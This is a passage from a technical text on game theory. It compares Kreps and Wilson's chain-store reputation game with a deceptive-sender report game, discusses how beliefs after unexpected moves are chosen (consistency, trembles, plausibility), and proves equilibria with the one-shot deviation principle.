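The games differ in how much the informed player gains by hiding its type. A weak incumbent earns $a$, its best possible payoff, in every stage in which an entrant stays out, and 0 once it is exposed. The malevolent sender does better when the receiver ignores her than when she tells the truth to a receiver who trusts her, so she has far less reason to hide her type.

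In the chain-store game, the weak incumbent behaves exactly like the strong one for most of a long game and starts to randomise only near the end, when few towns remain to protect. The timing is reversed in the deceptive-sender game, where almost half of malevolent senders lie in the first period.

The gains also differ in size. When one incumbent in ten is strong, the entrants' doubt raises a weak incumbent's payoff by 34 over twenty stages. When one sender in five is benevolent and the key weight is 5, the receiver's doubt raises a malevolent sender's payoff by only 0.13, because she gives up some payoff each time she tells the truth to disguise herself. The incumbent gives up payoff only when an entrant comes in, and for most of the game its readiness to fight keeps all the entrants out.

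Both sides randomise in the chain-store game because an entrant has only two actions, whereas the receiver in the report game has a continuous choice. The backward solution of the chain-store game is also more general. Its thresholds $b^n$ do not depend on the prior, so one calculation covers every prior and every number of towns. In the report game, a change in the share of benevolent senders changes the receiver's distance in each of the first five periods.

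## Choosing beliefs after messages that should never occur

The chain-store solution included beliefs for two situations that its strategies never produce: an acquiescence at a stage where both types should fight, and a fight by an incumbent that has already shown itself to be weak. Bayes' rule is undefined in both cases, as it was after the unsent message in the pooling example. Kreps and Wilson set the belief that the incumbent is strong to 0 in both. They had limited freedom in choosing these beliefs.

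### A belief that decides the outcome

Suppose again that one incumbent in ten is strong, with $b=1/2$ and $a=2$, and that entrant 10 enters by mistake. We have seen that a weak incumbent then earns 11 by fighting, but its payoff from acquiescing depends on what the remaining entrants would believe afterwards.

| Belief after acquiescence | Total from acquiescing | Total from fighting | Better choice |
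|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11 | Fight |
| 0.05 | 10 | 11 | Fight |
| 0.07 | 12 | 11 | Acquiesce |

If the belief after an acquiescence were 0.07, entrants 9 to 4 would still stay out, so a weak incumbent would have no reason to fight. Entrant 10 would foresee this and enter. A weak incumbent would then normally acquiesce, and the belief after an acquiescence would be 0 by Bayes' rule. A belief of 0.07 therefore cannot support this equilibrium, and Kreps and Wilson point out that it has to be below 1/16. The early entrants stay out because of this belief, although nobody comes to hold it in equilibrium.

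### From the weakest restriction to the strongest

At a minimum, a modeller requires that the players' strategies are sequentially rational and that beliefs follow Bayes' rule at the points the strategies reach. Watson (2025) calls the result a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium: Consistency Conditions for Practical Definitions*. Some papers drop the word "weak", including *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026). The distinction hardly matters in a single-round game because every perfect Bayesian equilibrium is also a sequential equilibrium, as *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) notes.

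The choice of beliefs after messages that should never occur matters a great deal in a repeated game. In the chain-store game with twenty stages, $a=2$, $b=1/2$ and a prior of one in a million that the incumbent is strong, only entrant 20 is sure to stay out in the previous section's equilibrium, and a weak incumbent earns 2. Suppose instead that entrants give the strong type a probability of 0.9 after any fight and 0 after any acquiescence. A single fight would then deter all the remaining entrants, so both types would fight any of entrants 20 to 2. All nineteen therefore stay out, and a weak incumbent earns 38. Every choice is optimal given the beliefs, and Bayes' rule does not restrict the 0.9 because no fight takes place on the path before the last stage.

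Fudenberg and Tirole (1991), in *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium*, closed this gap for multi-stage games in which chance draws the players' types independently at the start and everybody sees every action. Their conditions require receivers to apply Bayes' rule from one stage to the next wherever it can be applied, even when they start from a belief formed after an event that should not have happened. In the example, both types are certain to fight entrant 20, so a fight must leave the belief at one in a million, and the 38 disappears. The conditions also let a player's action change beliefs only about that player's own type. An unexpected entry therefore cannot make later entrants think the incumbent is weak, because the entrant who came in knows no more about the incumbent's type than they do. Finally, the conditions keep beliefs about different players' types independent.

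The report game falls outside this class, since chance draws a new state in every period and only the sender sees it at first. Suppose she tells a lie that should never occur in equilibrium. Under the weakest condition, the receiver may then believe anything about the next state, although chance will draw it by the same fair toss as before. Watson's condition, plain consistency, rules this out. If a player treats two parts of what has happened, or will happen, as independent, and then learns something about each part separately, he must update his beliefs about each part separately. If what he learns about one part had probability zero, so that Bayes' rule fails there, he must still use the rule for the other part.

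Watson's main example is a sender who chooses a test, much as the builder chose a binding reporting rule. The state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the sender does not see it. The receiver sees which test she chose and its result, then takes action 0 or 1. His payoff from action 0 is 0, and his payoff from action 1 is 1 in state 1 and −2 in state 0. She always wants action 1. Her best test always reports 1 in state 1 and reports 1 half of the time in state 0. A report of 1 then makes state 1 two thirds likely, which is just enough for him to take action 1, so he takes it three quarters of the time.

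There is also a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which she chooses a test that always reveals the state and gets her way only half of the time. She doesn't switch because, if she chose the other test and it reported 1, he would be certain that the state was 0. He would be inferring from her choice something that she doesn't know herself. Plain consistency excludes this belief because, even if her choice surprises him, he still has to judge the state from the prior and the result. Watson lets the analyst impose plain consistency only where it is needed. Even a moderate use of it guarantees subgame perfection, which the weakest condition doesn't.

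Kreps and Wilson's own requirement is stronger than any of these. Let $\sigma$ be the strategies and $\mu$ the beliefs. The assessment $(\sigma,\mu)$ is consistent if there is a sequence of strategies $\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\ldots$ such that

1. each $\sigma^m$ gives every available action a positive probability,
2. $\sigma^m$ converges to $\sigma$, and
3. the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives under $\sigma^m$ converge to $\mu$.

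Game theorists call the small extra probabilities trembles. With trembles, Bayes' rule gives beliefs at every decision point, and the beliefs to use are their limits as the trembles shrink to zero. The trembles don't have to be optimal choices, because only the limiting strategies have to be optimal. However, a single sequence of trembles must produce all the beliefs. In *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026), for example, a buyer who may hold different private signals about an asset has to interpret a price that nobody should have quoted, and his beliefs must come from the same trembles whichever signal he holds. According to Manea, consistency implies all the conditions usually attached to perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

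In a single-round game, requiring beliefs to come from small mistakes, or trembles, rules out no belief. To make the receiver believe $\mu(t\mid m)$ after an unsent message $m$, suppose type $t$ sends it by mistake with probability $\varepsilon\,\mu(t\mid m)/\pi(t)$, or with probability $\varepsilon^2$ if $\mu(t\mid m)=0$. The belief given by Bayes' rule then approaches $\mu(t\mid m)$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero. Manea and Dilmé (2024, *Sequentially Stable Outcomes*) both use the beer-or-quiche game of Cho and Kreps as an example. Nine senders in ten are strong and prefer beer for breakfast, and the rest are weak and prefer quiche. The receiver wants to fight only the weak ones, and every sender cares more about avoiding a fight than about breakfast. In one sequential equilibrium everybody eats quiche, because the receiver would fight anyone who ordered beer. To be willing to fight,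 he must think a beer drinker is at least as likely to be weak as strong, so weak senders must be at least nine times as likely as strong ones to order beer by mistake.

### How rare each mistake has to be

The same calculation in the chain-store game shows which beliefs its equilibrium can tolerate. With a belief of 0.1, entrant 3 enters, and a weak incumbent acquiesces with probability 2/3. Suppose that this happens, that entrant 2 also enters, and that the incumbent now fights. A strong incumbent could have got here by acquiescing at stage 3 by mistake, with probability $s$, and then fighting as planned. A weak one could have acquiesced as planned and then fought by mistake, with probability $w$. The belief that the incumbent is strong is therefore

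$$r=\frac{0.1\,s}{0.1\,s+0.9\times\tfrac23\,w}=\frac{\rho}{\rho+6},\qquad \rho=\frac{s}{w}.$$

Both mistakes become vanishingly rare in the limit, but their ratio $\rho$ can be anything, and so can the belief.

| Ratio $\rho$ of strong to weak mistakes | Belief $r$ after the fight | What entrant 1 does | Gain to a weak incumbent from fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tends to 0 | 0 | Enters | −1 |
| 1 | 1/7 | Enters | −1 |
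| 6 | 1/2 | Is indifferent | 0 if it stays out half of the time |
| 60 | 10/11 | Stays out | 1 |

If the ratio is above 6, a weak incumbent that has just exposed itself would win back its reputation with one fight, so it would fight, contrary to its strategy. In general, after an unexpected fight at stage $n$, the belief must not exceed the next entrant's threshold, $b^{n-1}$. If the belief equals the threshold, the equilibrium still holds as long as the next entrant stays out with probability at most $1/a$.

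At early stages, deterrence breaks down even if both types make mistakes equally often. When entrant 10 comes in, both types should fight, so acquiescing is a mistake for either. If they are equally likely to make it, the belief stays at 0.1, which is above the limit of 1/16. In general, the belief is $\rho/(\rho+9)$, where $\rho$ is now the strong type's rate of mistaken acquiescence divided by the weak type's, and it is below 1/16 only if $\rho$ is below 0.6. Assuming such a $\rho$ is easy to defend here, since acquiescing immediately lowers a strong incumbent's payoff but spares a weak one the loss from fighting.

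Kreps and Wilson left the proof that their beliefs are consistent to the reader, but suitable trembles are easy to find. In a game of $N$ stages, let a weak incumbent make each mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ and a strong one acquiesce with probability $\varepsilon^{N+1}$. After any acquiescence, a strong incumbent must have made at least one mistake of probability $\varepsilon^{N+1}$. A weak one has made at most $N$ mistakes, with a combined probability of at least $\varepsilon^N$. The odds that the incumbent is strong are therefore at most of order $\varepsilon$, and they vanish in the limit however often it has fought since. The entrants' mistakes are equally likely against both types, so they cancel out of the odds.

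### A certainty that has to be reversed

Once these beliefs reach 0 or 1, they never change again, a rule that some authors impose on perfect Bayesian equilibria in general. Osborne and Rubinstein call it "never dissuaded once convinced", and Dilmé counts it among the ad hoc requirements that authors add when an equilibrium concept leaves too many equilibria.

The report game breaks the rule. In the version with a key weight of 5 and $\alpha=1/5$, a true message in period 5 lowers the belief that the sender is malevolent to 0. Suppose she then lies in period 6. The benevolent type cannot lie, so the sender must be malevolent and must have told the truth in period 5 by mistake. However rare that mistake is, the belief has to jump from 0 to 1.

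The equilibrium also depends on the jump. A malevolent sender who waits until period 6 to lie earns 0.92 from her first five truths, 1 from the lie and 3.5 from the fourteen periods in which the receiver ignores her. Her total is 5.42, less than the 6.13 she would earn by following the equilibrium. If the receiver's certainty could never change, she could lie in all of the last fifteen periods and be believed each time. She would then earn 15.92, so every malevolent sender would wait.

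The chain-store game allows a wider choice of beliefs because a strong incumbent can acquiesce, even though it never wants to. The report game would allow the same choice if the benevolent sender could lie but preferred not to. A lie in period 6 would then be either a benevolent sender's mistake or the planned lie of a malevolent sender who had made a mistake in period 5. If the two mistakes were equally likely, the belief that she is malevolent would return to 0.354, its value just before period 5.

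A belief of 0 or 1 must change when the supposedly certain type could not have done what the receiver saw. Otherwise, the modeller has to choose whether to let it change. In *Switching Away From Probability One Beliefs*, Nöldeke and van Damme (1990) examined the rule that such a belief stays fixed whenever it can. They found the rule dubious as a starting assumption for repeated signalling games and showed that it generally forces the sender's types to behave too much alike. They advise against dismissing equilibria that violate it, because these may reflect genuine reputation effects. Lecture notes on perfect Bayesian equilibrium from Ohio State University describe a more flexible practice, in which observers form a new belief when an action contradicts the current one and update from there until another action contradicts it.

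### When a fight counts as a sign of weakness

Consistency permits the strange belief that an incumbent who fights is less likely to be strong. Kreps and Wilson give an example with two stages, $b=1/2$ and a prior of 2/3 that the incumbent is strong. Entrant 2 enters, and both types of incumbent acquiesce. Acquiescence leaves entrant 1's belief at 2/3, above its threshold of 1/2, so it stays out. A fight would lower the belief to 1/4, so entrant 1 would enter.

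Given these beliefs, no player wants to deviate. A strong incumbent loses 1 by acquiescing and then gains $a$ when entrant 1 stays out, but would earn 0 in each stage by fighting. A weak incumbent earns $a$ by acquiescing and −1 by fighting. Entrant 2 earns 1/2. The belief of 1/4 is also consistent, if weak incumbents fight by mistake six times as often as strong ones. In the equilibrium of the previous section, both entrants stay out and either type of incumbent earns $2a$.

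Kreps and Wilson consider the example a legitimate sequential equilibrium but not a sensible one, since a strong incumbent seems at least as likely as a weak one to fight when it shouldn't. They therefore call beliefs plausible if replacing acquiescences with fights, with the rest of the history unchanged, never lowers the belief that the incumbent is strong. The example fails this test because 1/4 is less than 2/3. Their second proposition is that, unless the prior equals one of the thresholds $b^n$, every sequential equilibrium with plausible beliefs leads to the same play and payoffs as the one already described. Only behaviour off the path can differ.

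Plausibility is an extra assumption about how to interpret surprises, and sequential rationality doesn't imply it. In terms of trembles, it means that a strong incumbent fights by mistake at least as often as a weak one. It also requires that everyone can tell in advance which action points to which type. That is clear for fights and price wars, but in Morris's model of the biased adviser, a recommendation that proved right lowered her reputation, which few people would have guessed without solving the model.

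Payoffs can sometimes indicate which type sent an unexpected message. Cho and Kreps proposed the intuitive criterion, which tells the receiver to rule out any type that could not gain from the message however he responded, provided that another type could. In the quiche equilibrium, a weak sender already has her favourite breakfast and avoids a fight, so only a strong one could gain by ordering beer. Similarly, in the two-stage example, a weak incumbent earns $a$ in equilibrium and could get at most $a-1$ by fighting, while a strong one earns $a-1$ and could get $a$. Entrant 1 should therefore take a fight as a sign of strength and stay out. The strong incumbent would then prefer to fight, so the equilibrium fails.

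Dilmé tests outcomes against small mistakes, called trembles, rather than by which type had a motive to deviate. He shows that an outcome belongs to a sequential equilibrium if it survives some sequence of trembles, allowing for very slightly suboptimal choices. He calls an outcome sequentially stable if it survives every such sequence, and proves that every finite game has at least one sequentially stable outcome. The outcome in the two-stage example is not sequentially stable. Suppose both types fight by mistake equally often. A weak incumbent never fights on purpose, because that would lower its payoff by at least 1, so after a fight the probability that the incumbent is strong is at least 2/3. Entrant 1 then stays out, and a strong incumbent gains 1 by fighting.

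### Objections to trembles

Trembles are a mathematical device, and they don't explain what a player who holds the resulting belief thinks has happened. Kreps and Wilson claimed that a player with consistent beliefs could always explain a surprise by a single alternative strategy that his opponents might have been following. Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, gave a counterexample. The explanation may have to be a mixture of several alternatives, which makes the opponents' strategies correlated, as though they had deviated together. If a modeller allows that kind of correlation, it is hard to justify excluding the other kinds that consistency forbids. This difficulty doesn't arise with a single sender, because a mixture of one player's strategies is itself a strategy for that player.

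Kreps and Ramey's other objection does affect the games here. Even when a single alternative strategy explains an unexpected move, it can contradict the assumption that everybody will follow the original strategies from now on. Suppose an exposed incumbent fights at stage 5 and entrant 4 still believes that it is weak. The only explanation is that exposed weak incumbents sometimes fight, yet entrant 4 enters because it is certain that this incumbent will acquiesce.

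Consistency also requires all the players to explain a surprise in the same way. Manea reports the objection that players have no reason to share a theory about something that was not supposed to happen, and the reply that equilibrium analysis already assumes they agree about what everybody will do. The report game has only one receiver, so nobody has to agree with him. Agreement matters in the chain-store game, because a weak incumbent's incentive to fight depends on what every later entrant would conclude.

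Consistency is also hard to check in practice, because it requires a whole sequence of strategies. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, use a weaker condition due to Giacomo Bonanno, which replaces the sequence with a ranking of histories by plausibility. A planned action leaves a history as plausible as before, and an unplanned one makes it less plausible. At each decision point, the player gives positive probability only to the most plausible histories. If an incumbent acquiesces and then fights, the modeller only has to decide whether a strong type acquiescing or a weak type fighting is the more plausible mistake. Their algorithm uses this condition to compute equilibria of two-player games.

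### When there are infinitely many messages

Trembles must give every action a positive probability, which is impossible if a player can choose any number in an interval, as the receiver can in the report game. Ettinger and Jehiel still use the term "sequential equilibrium" for this game. This causes no problem because the receiver has no private information, so nobody needs to draw conclusions from his actions. Only the sender's messages have to tremble, and since there are only two, each can have a positive probability.

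When messages form a continuum, there may be no sequentially rational equilibrium. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck, 2026) gives an example, essentially due to van Damme and Manelli. Ann's type $t$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability. She chooses a number $a$ between −1 and 1, and Bob sees it and chooses $b$, which is −1 or 1. He earns $ab$, so he matches the sign of $a$. She earns $-|t-b+a|$, so she wants him to choose her type and wants $a$ as close to 0 as possible. Type 1 would like to choose the smallest positive number, but there isn't one, so only $a=0$ could be optimal for her. By the same argument, only $a=0$ could be optimal for type −1. Bob would then see 0 from both types and could not match both.

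Most applied papers therefore state beliefs directly and call the result a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In a version of Spence's model where schooling can take any value, the modeller can assume that the employer takes any unexpected level of schooling as proof of low ability. Suppose half the workers have ability 1 and half have ability 2, the wage equals expected ability, and schooling $e$ costs a worker $e$ divided by her ability. Then for any $e$ up to 0.5 there is an equilibrium in which every worker gets exactly that much schooling. At 0.5, a low-ability worker is left with 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, the same as she would earn with no schooling.

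Another option is to restrict the sender to a finite grid of messages, where consistency applies unchanged. Watson extended plain consistency to infinite games so that authors could at least name the condition they were imposing. Greinecker and colleagues define a form of sequential equilibrium for games with a continuum of actions and prove that it exists if the information players receive varies continuously with earlier actions. This condition can hold when the receiver reads each message with some noise, but it fails when the receiver sees exactly which of a continuum of messages the sender chose.

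## Proving the equilibrium by checking one-shot deviations

Once we have the beliefs, we still have to show that every player's strategy is sequentially rational. Comparing each strategy with every alternative is infeasible. In the report game, even a malevolent sender who bases her choices only on which of her earlier messages were true can face 1,048,575 different situations over the twenty periods. She can lie or tell the truth in each, so the number of possible plans has more than 300,000 digits.

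Game theorists test one-shot deviations, which change the action at a single decision point and then return to the original strategy. According to the one-shot deviation principle, if no such change helps at any decision point, no plan helps, however many changes it makes. The sender's equilibrium strategy depends only on the period and on whether she has already lied, so 39 tests cover all her situations: one for each of the twenty periods if she has not lied, and one for each of the nineteen periods that can follow a lie.

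Ray's *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle* traces the result to David Blackwell's 1965 work on dynamic programming, the method of solving a many-stage decision problem backwards. Blackwell considered problems with a single decision-maker. The result carries over to games because each player faces such a problem when the other players' strategies are held fixed.

### Undoing the last departure

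Let $\sigma$ be the strategy we want to test, and let $V_\tau(x)$ be the player's expected payoff from point $x$ on if she follows plan $\tau$. In a game with finitely many stages, if $\sigma$ passes every one-shot test, then no plan does better from any point, so $V_\tau(x) \le V_\sigma(x)$ for every $\tau$ and $x$.

1. Find the last stage in which $\tau$ departs from $\sigma$, and let $y$ be any point in that stage where it does. From the next stage on, the two plans agree, so at $y$ the plan $\tau$ is a one-shot deviation. Since $\sigma$ passes the test there, $V_\tau(y)\le V_\sigma(y)$.
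2. Change $\tau$ so that it follows $\sigma$ throughout that stage, and leave its earlier actions alone. The player reaches each point $y$ as often as before and has earned the same on the way. What she expects from $y$ on has not fallen, so her payoff from $x$ has not fallen either.
3. The new plan still beats $\sigma$ from $x$, and it departs from $\sigma$ in one stage fewer. Repeat the first two steps until no departures remain. The plan is then $\sigma$ itself, which would have to earn more than $\sigma$.

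In the report game with a key weight of 5 and $\alpha=1/5$, a malevolent sender who has told the truth four times should lie in period 5. Suppose she plans instead to wait until period 8 to lie, which earns her 4.63 from period 5 on. Her last departure from the equilibrium strategy is the true message in period 7. Undoing it, by lying in period 7, raises her payoff to 4.88. Undoing the departure in period 6 raises it to 5.13, and undoing the one in period 5 returns her to the equilibrium strategy, which earns 5.84.

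A profitable plan often includes steps that lower the sender's immediate payoff, since she has to tell some truths before she can exploit the trust they build. The one-shot deviation principle guarantees only that, if such a plan exists, a single change would raise the player's payoff at some decision point, which the player may reach only after an earlier deviation.

The proof removes deviations one stage at a time, so it also covers the receiver in the report game, who has infinitely many actions in each of finitely many periods. *Rational Planning in Multistage Games* (Battigalli, 2026) proves the principle by induction in the other direction, starting from the last stage. At the last stage, the one-shot test is the same as a test of the whole remaining plan. If the two tests agree whenever at most $k$ stages remain, they also agree when $k+1$ remain.

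Ray requires that if two courses of action split at some point, the player ranks them the same way from the start as from the point of the split. Adding up expected payoffs satisfies this, but some preferences don't. For example, suppose a student counts every later payoff at half its value. Signing up for a course gives him $-0.5$ today, studying gives $-2$ tomorrow, and passing gives $3.6$ the day after. Tomorrow, studying will look worth $-2+1.8=-0.2$, so he will drop out, and signing up only to drop out gives $-0.5$. The strategy "don't sign up, and drop out if signed up" therefore passes both one-shot tests. Yet today, signing up and studying looks worth $-0.5+\tfrac12(-2+3.6)=0.3$, which is better than the 0 he gets from not signing up.

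### Games without a last stage

In an infinite game, a plan may deviate from $\sigma$ infinitely often, and then there is no last deviation to undo. Suppose a sender earns 1 if she tells the truth forever and 0 if she ever lies. If her strategy is to lie at every stage, no one-shot deviation raises her payoff, because after one true message she lies at the next stage and still earns 0. But telling the truth forever would earn her 1.

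Ray rules this out with a continuity condition, which requires any two courses of play that agree for long enough to have nearly equal payoffs. The condition fails here because two senders can play identically for a million stages and still end up with payoffs of 1 and 0. Discounting ensures continuity as long as the payoffs per stage are bounded.

The proof then needs only one extra step. Suppose the builder's strategy is to propose a project at every stage, she earns between 0 and 1 per stage, and her discount factor is 0.9. Her earnings after the first 44 stages are worth at most $0.9^{44}/(1-0.9)$, or 0.097. A plan that beat her strategy by 0.1 would therefore still beat it if she returned to her strategy after 44 stages. But this shortened plan departs from her strategy only finitely many times, so the finite proof shows that it can't beat it. The same argument rules out smaller gains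 with a later cut-off.

This is why we only had to compare the gain from one lie with the loss from the silence that follows when we looked at the builder's honesty. If one lie doesn't benefit the builder when $\beta$ exceeds 3/4, then no pattern of lies does.

### Beliefs after one's own deviation

The proof uses the fact that the payoff at $x$ is an average of the payoffs at the later points $y$. A player who can't see everything computes each of these payoffs using his belief at that point. The average equals his payoff at $x$ only if his belief at $y$ is his belief at $x$, updated by Bayes' rule. This has to hold even at points he reaches only by deviating, because the proof uses the payoffs there too.

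A fair coin lies under a cup. A single player, who cannot see the coin, can stop, which pays 0, or continue. If he continues, he can bet on heads, which pays 3 if the coin shows heads and −1 if it shows tails, or quit, which pays −0.1. One strategy is to stop at the first stage and quit at the second, with the belief at the second stage that the coin certainly shows tails.

At the second stage, betting looks worth −1 and quitting −0.1, so quitting passes the one-shot check. At the first stage, continuing and then quitting is worth −0.1 and stopping is worth 0, so stopping passes too. Yet continuing and then betting earns $\tfrac12\times3-\tfrac12\times1=1$ on average. The proof fails at the step that replaces betting with quitting, because this change gains 0.9 under the player's second-stage belief but loses 1.1 under the belief he held when he made the plan.

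He learned nothing about the coin by continuing, so his belief in heads should still be 1/2. The second-stage test detects the mistake at that belief, and at any belief above 0.225, because betting then looks better than quitting. The player in Battigalli's earlier example, who stopped because he expected to change his mind if he continued, makes the same error. By his own belief at the time, continuing and making the right guess would have earned him 3, but he settled for 1.

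The working paper *The One-Deviation Principle for Sequential Rationality* (1992) presents the principle for games with hidden information as a decentralisation result, because good choices made separately at each decision point add up to a good plan. The published version, *The One-Shot-Deviation Principle for Sequential Rationality* (Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth, 1996), proved that pre-consistency, a weak condition on beliefs, is enough for the principle to hold. *A Note on the One-Deviation Property in Extensive Form Games* (Perea, 2002) weakened the condition further, to updating consistency, and showed that the principle requires it.

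By the necessity result, if a player's beliefs break the condition, then for some payoffs a strategy passes the one-shot tests even though a longer deviation beats it. With other payoffs the wrong belief may do no harm. For example, a player who wrongly gives heads a probability of 0.4 at the second stage still sees that betting is worth 0.6, and the test works. But if heads paid 1.3 and quitting cost 0.05, the same belief would make betting look worth −0.08 and hide a true gain of 0.15.

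Watson gives an easily applied version called minimal consistency. Between one decision point and his next, a player keeps to his own plan and updates his belief about the other players and chance. He must use Bayes' rule for this update whenever the others' behaviour, as he understands it, gives the later point positive probability. That probability doesn't depend on his own moves, so the rule applies in the coin example even though he was supposed to stop.

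Minimal consistency doesn't restrict a player's beliefs after another player makes a move to which she gave zero probability. Battigalli, Catonini and Manili (2021), in *Belief change, Rationality, and Strategic Reasoning in Sequential Games*, describe a game in which Isa goes left or right, certain that Joe is quitting at the same time. If Joe continues instead, their weakest notion of consistency lets her belief about his next move depend on whether she went left or right, although she has learned the same thing about him in both cases. This looks odd, but the one-shot deviation principle still holds. Isa gave zero probability to Joe continuing, so what she believes after he does so doesn't affect her earlier calculations.

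Whether one-shot tests are enough also depends on the equilibrium concept. Merotto and Wolitzky (2026), in *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, compare whole strategies at each decision point, so their definition of sequential rationality rejects "stop, then quit" under any second-stage belief. Watson's definition tests one decision point at a time and would accept this strategy if he did not also require minimal consistency. Merotto and Wolitzky's condition on beliefs lets a player treat his own unexpected decision to continue as a sign of tails, so one-shot tests can't always replace the comparison of whole strategies under their concept.

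This difficulty does not arise in a sequential equilibrium. Under the trembles that define consistency, a player's own mistakes are independent of everyone else's and of chance, so he learns nothing about the coin from them.

### The report game

The benevolent sender follows a fixed rule, so we only need to test the malevolent sender and the receiver. We take the version with a key weight of 5 and $\alpha=1/5$, and use the distances that Ettinger and Jehiel publish.

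A malevolent sender who has already lied earns a quarter of each period's weight whatever she says, so lying half of the time passes.

When the sender has a clean record, a lie and a true message give the payoffs used in the indifference equations. The next table adds up these payoffs from each period to the end of the game.

| Period, after a clean record | Lie now | Tell the truth now, then follow the strategy | What the strategy prescribes |
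|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.13 | 6.13 | Mix |
| 2 | 5.98 | 5.98 | Mix |
| 3 | 5.88 | 5.88 | Mix |
| 4 | 5.84 | 5.84 | Mix |
| 5 | 5.84 | 5.13 | Lie |
| 6 | 4.50 | 4.25 | Lie |
| 19 | 1.25 | 1.00 | Lie |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0 | Lie |

If the sender lies in period 5, she earns $5\times0.646^2$, or 2.09, in that period and 3.75 over the next fifteen, for a total of 5.84. If she tells the truth, she earns $5\times0.354^2$, or 0.63, in period 5. The receiver then believes her completely in period 6, so the prescribed lie earns her 1, and the last fourteen periods add 3.5, for a total of 5.13.

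The period 5 test is the earlier indifference condition with an inequality in place of the equals sign and a distance of 0 in period 6:

$$\delta_5(1-2d_5)>\tfrac34.$$

The left side exceeds the right by 0.71 here. The difference is 0.89 when the key weight is 10. It falls to 0.21 when one sender in ten is benevolent, because the receiver is then much more doubtful in the key period.

From period 6 to period 19, waiting one more period always lowers her payoff by a quarter. She gets 1 from a trusting receiver either way, but lying now replaces a period of telling the truth, which earns her nothing, with one that earns her a quarter. Period 20 is the last, so telling the truth there loses her the full 1. In equilibrium, no malevolent sender reaches any of these periods with a clean record, but the tests are still necessary because the 5.13 in the period 5 test assumes that she would lie in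 period 6.

The sender sees the state before she speaks, so she could, for example, lie only when the state is 1. The receiver keeps the same distance from either message, so every entry in the table holds for both states and such a plan gains her nothing.

The receiver's test is shorter because his action affects neither what he learns nor how the sender behaves later, so a one-shot deviation changes only his payoff in the current period. His strategy sets the distance equal to the chance of a false message, whether or not a lie is on record, and any other distance would lower his expected payoff. For example, deviating to a distance of 0.25 in period 5 would lower it by $5\times(0.354-0.25)^2$, or about 0.05.

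The condition on beliefs matters for the receiver, because he moves twenty times without knowing the sender's type. His beliefs satisfy the condition because he applies Bayes' rule after every message that the strategies allow, and his own action never changes his belief.

### Both types of incumbent

Kreps and Wilson prove their first proposition in the same way, by checking each player's choice at each point and then appealing to Bellman's optimality principle, the dynamic programming rule behind the one-shot test. The incumbent knows its own type and sees every move, so it needs no beliefs.

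When a strong incumbent faces an entrant, it earns 0 now by fighting and loses 1 by acquiescing. Acquiescing also convinces all later entrants that the incumbent is weak, so they all enter, and the strong incumbent fights them and earns 0 each time. Its total payoff from acquiescing is therefore −1. Its total payoff from fighting is at least 0, and more if fighting keeps some entrants out. For example, with $a=2$, $b=1/2$ and a belief of 0.1 at stage 3, the expected payoff from fighting is 1.5. The belief rises to 1/4, and entrant 2 stays out with probability 1/2. If entrant 2 stays out, the incumbent earns 2 at stage 2 and 0 at stage 1. If entrant 2 enters, the incumbent fights again, and entrant 1 stays out with probability 1/2, which gives an expected payoff of 1. A strong incumbent that has already acquiesced by mistake can't improve its reputation, but it still fights because in each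 stage fighting earns 0 and acquiescing loses 1.

A weak incumbent that acquiesces earns 0 at that stage and 0 afterwards. If it fights at stage $n$, it loses 1 and then earns $v_{n-1}$, the equilibrium value of the remaining stages at the new belief. The formula derived earlier gives $v_{n-1}$, so the test only requires looking it up.

| Belief $p$ when the entrant comes in at stage $n\ge2$ | Belief after a fight | Value of the later stages | Total from fighting | What the strategy prescribes |
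|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Acquiesce |
| Between 0 and $b^{n-1}$ | $b^{n-1}$ | 1 | 0 | Mix |
| Exactly $b^{n-1}$ | $b^{n-1}$ | 1 | 0 | Fight |
| Above $b^{n-1}$ | $p$ | At least $a$ | At least $a-1$ | Fight |

In each row, the prescribed action earns at least as much as the alternative. At stage 1 there are no later stages and fighting earns −1, so the weak incumbent acquiesces. The formula for $v_{n-1}$ assumes that everybody follows the strategies from stage $n-1$ on, as a one-shot test requires.

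Each entrant moves only once, so it can only make a one-shot deviation, and we derived its entry rule by comparing its two choices. Kreps and Wilson remark that the equilibrium is the same if a single rival faces the incumbent in every town, and leave the reader to verify it. The one-shot deviation principle is useful in that case, because such a rival could accept a loss in one town to learn the incumbent's type.

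Let $b=1/2$, with two stages left and a belief of 0.3. Under the strategy, the rival stays out because 0.3 is above 1/4. It then enters at the last stage and expects $0.5-0.3=0.2$. If it deviates and enters now, it meets a fight with probability 0.6 and expects to lose 0.1 at this stage. With probability 0.4 it discovers that the incumbent is weak and earns 0.5 at the last stage. After a fight, it expects nothing from the last stage. The last stage is therefore still worth 0.2 on average, so entering now earns 0.1 in total, less than the 0.2 from staying out, and the deviation fails. The information does not help because the rival would enter at the last stage at any belief up to 1/2, and a fight can at most make it indifferent there.

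### Errors that let a bad strategy pass

An analyst who tests only the points that the equilibrium reaches can approve strategies that aren't even Nash equilibria. One example is the earlier proposal that every malevolent sender lies in period 1 of the report game, with the added rule that a sender who tells the truth by mistake goes on telling it to the end. The lie earns 5.79 over the whole game, while one true message followed by the prescribed truths earns only 0.64. After the lie, every message earns the same, so the strategy passes every test on path. But a sender who told the truth four times and lied in period 5 would earn 9.39. The flaw shows up only off path, for instance in period 5 after a clean record, where a lie would earn 8.75 and the prescribed truths earn nothing.

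Another error is to let the receiver respond to a change of strategy that he can't observe. Suppose an analyst proposes that a sender who has already lied should lie in period 20 with probability 0.3, and that the receiver should choose a distance of 0.3. At that distance, a lie earns her 0.49 and the truth earns 0.09, so she should always lie, and the proposal isn't an equilibrium. If the analyst assumes that the receiver would respond to "always lie" with a distance of 1, he calculates that she would earn 0 by deviating. This is less than the 0.21 she earns on average from the proposed mixture, so he wrongly accepts the proposal.

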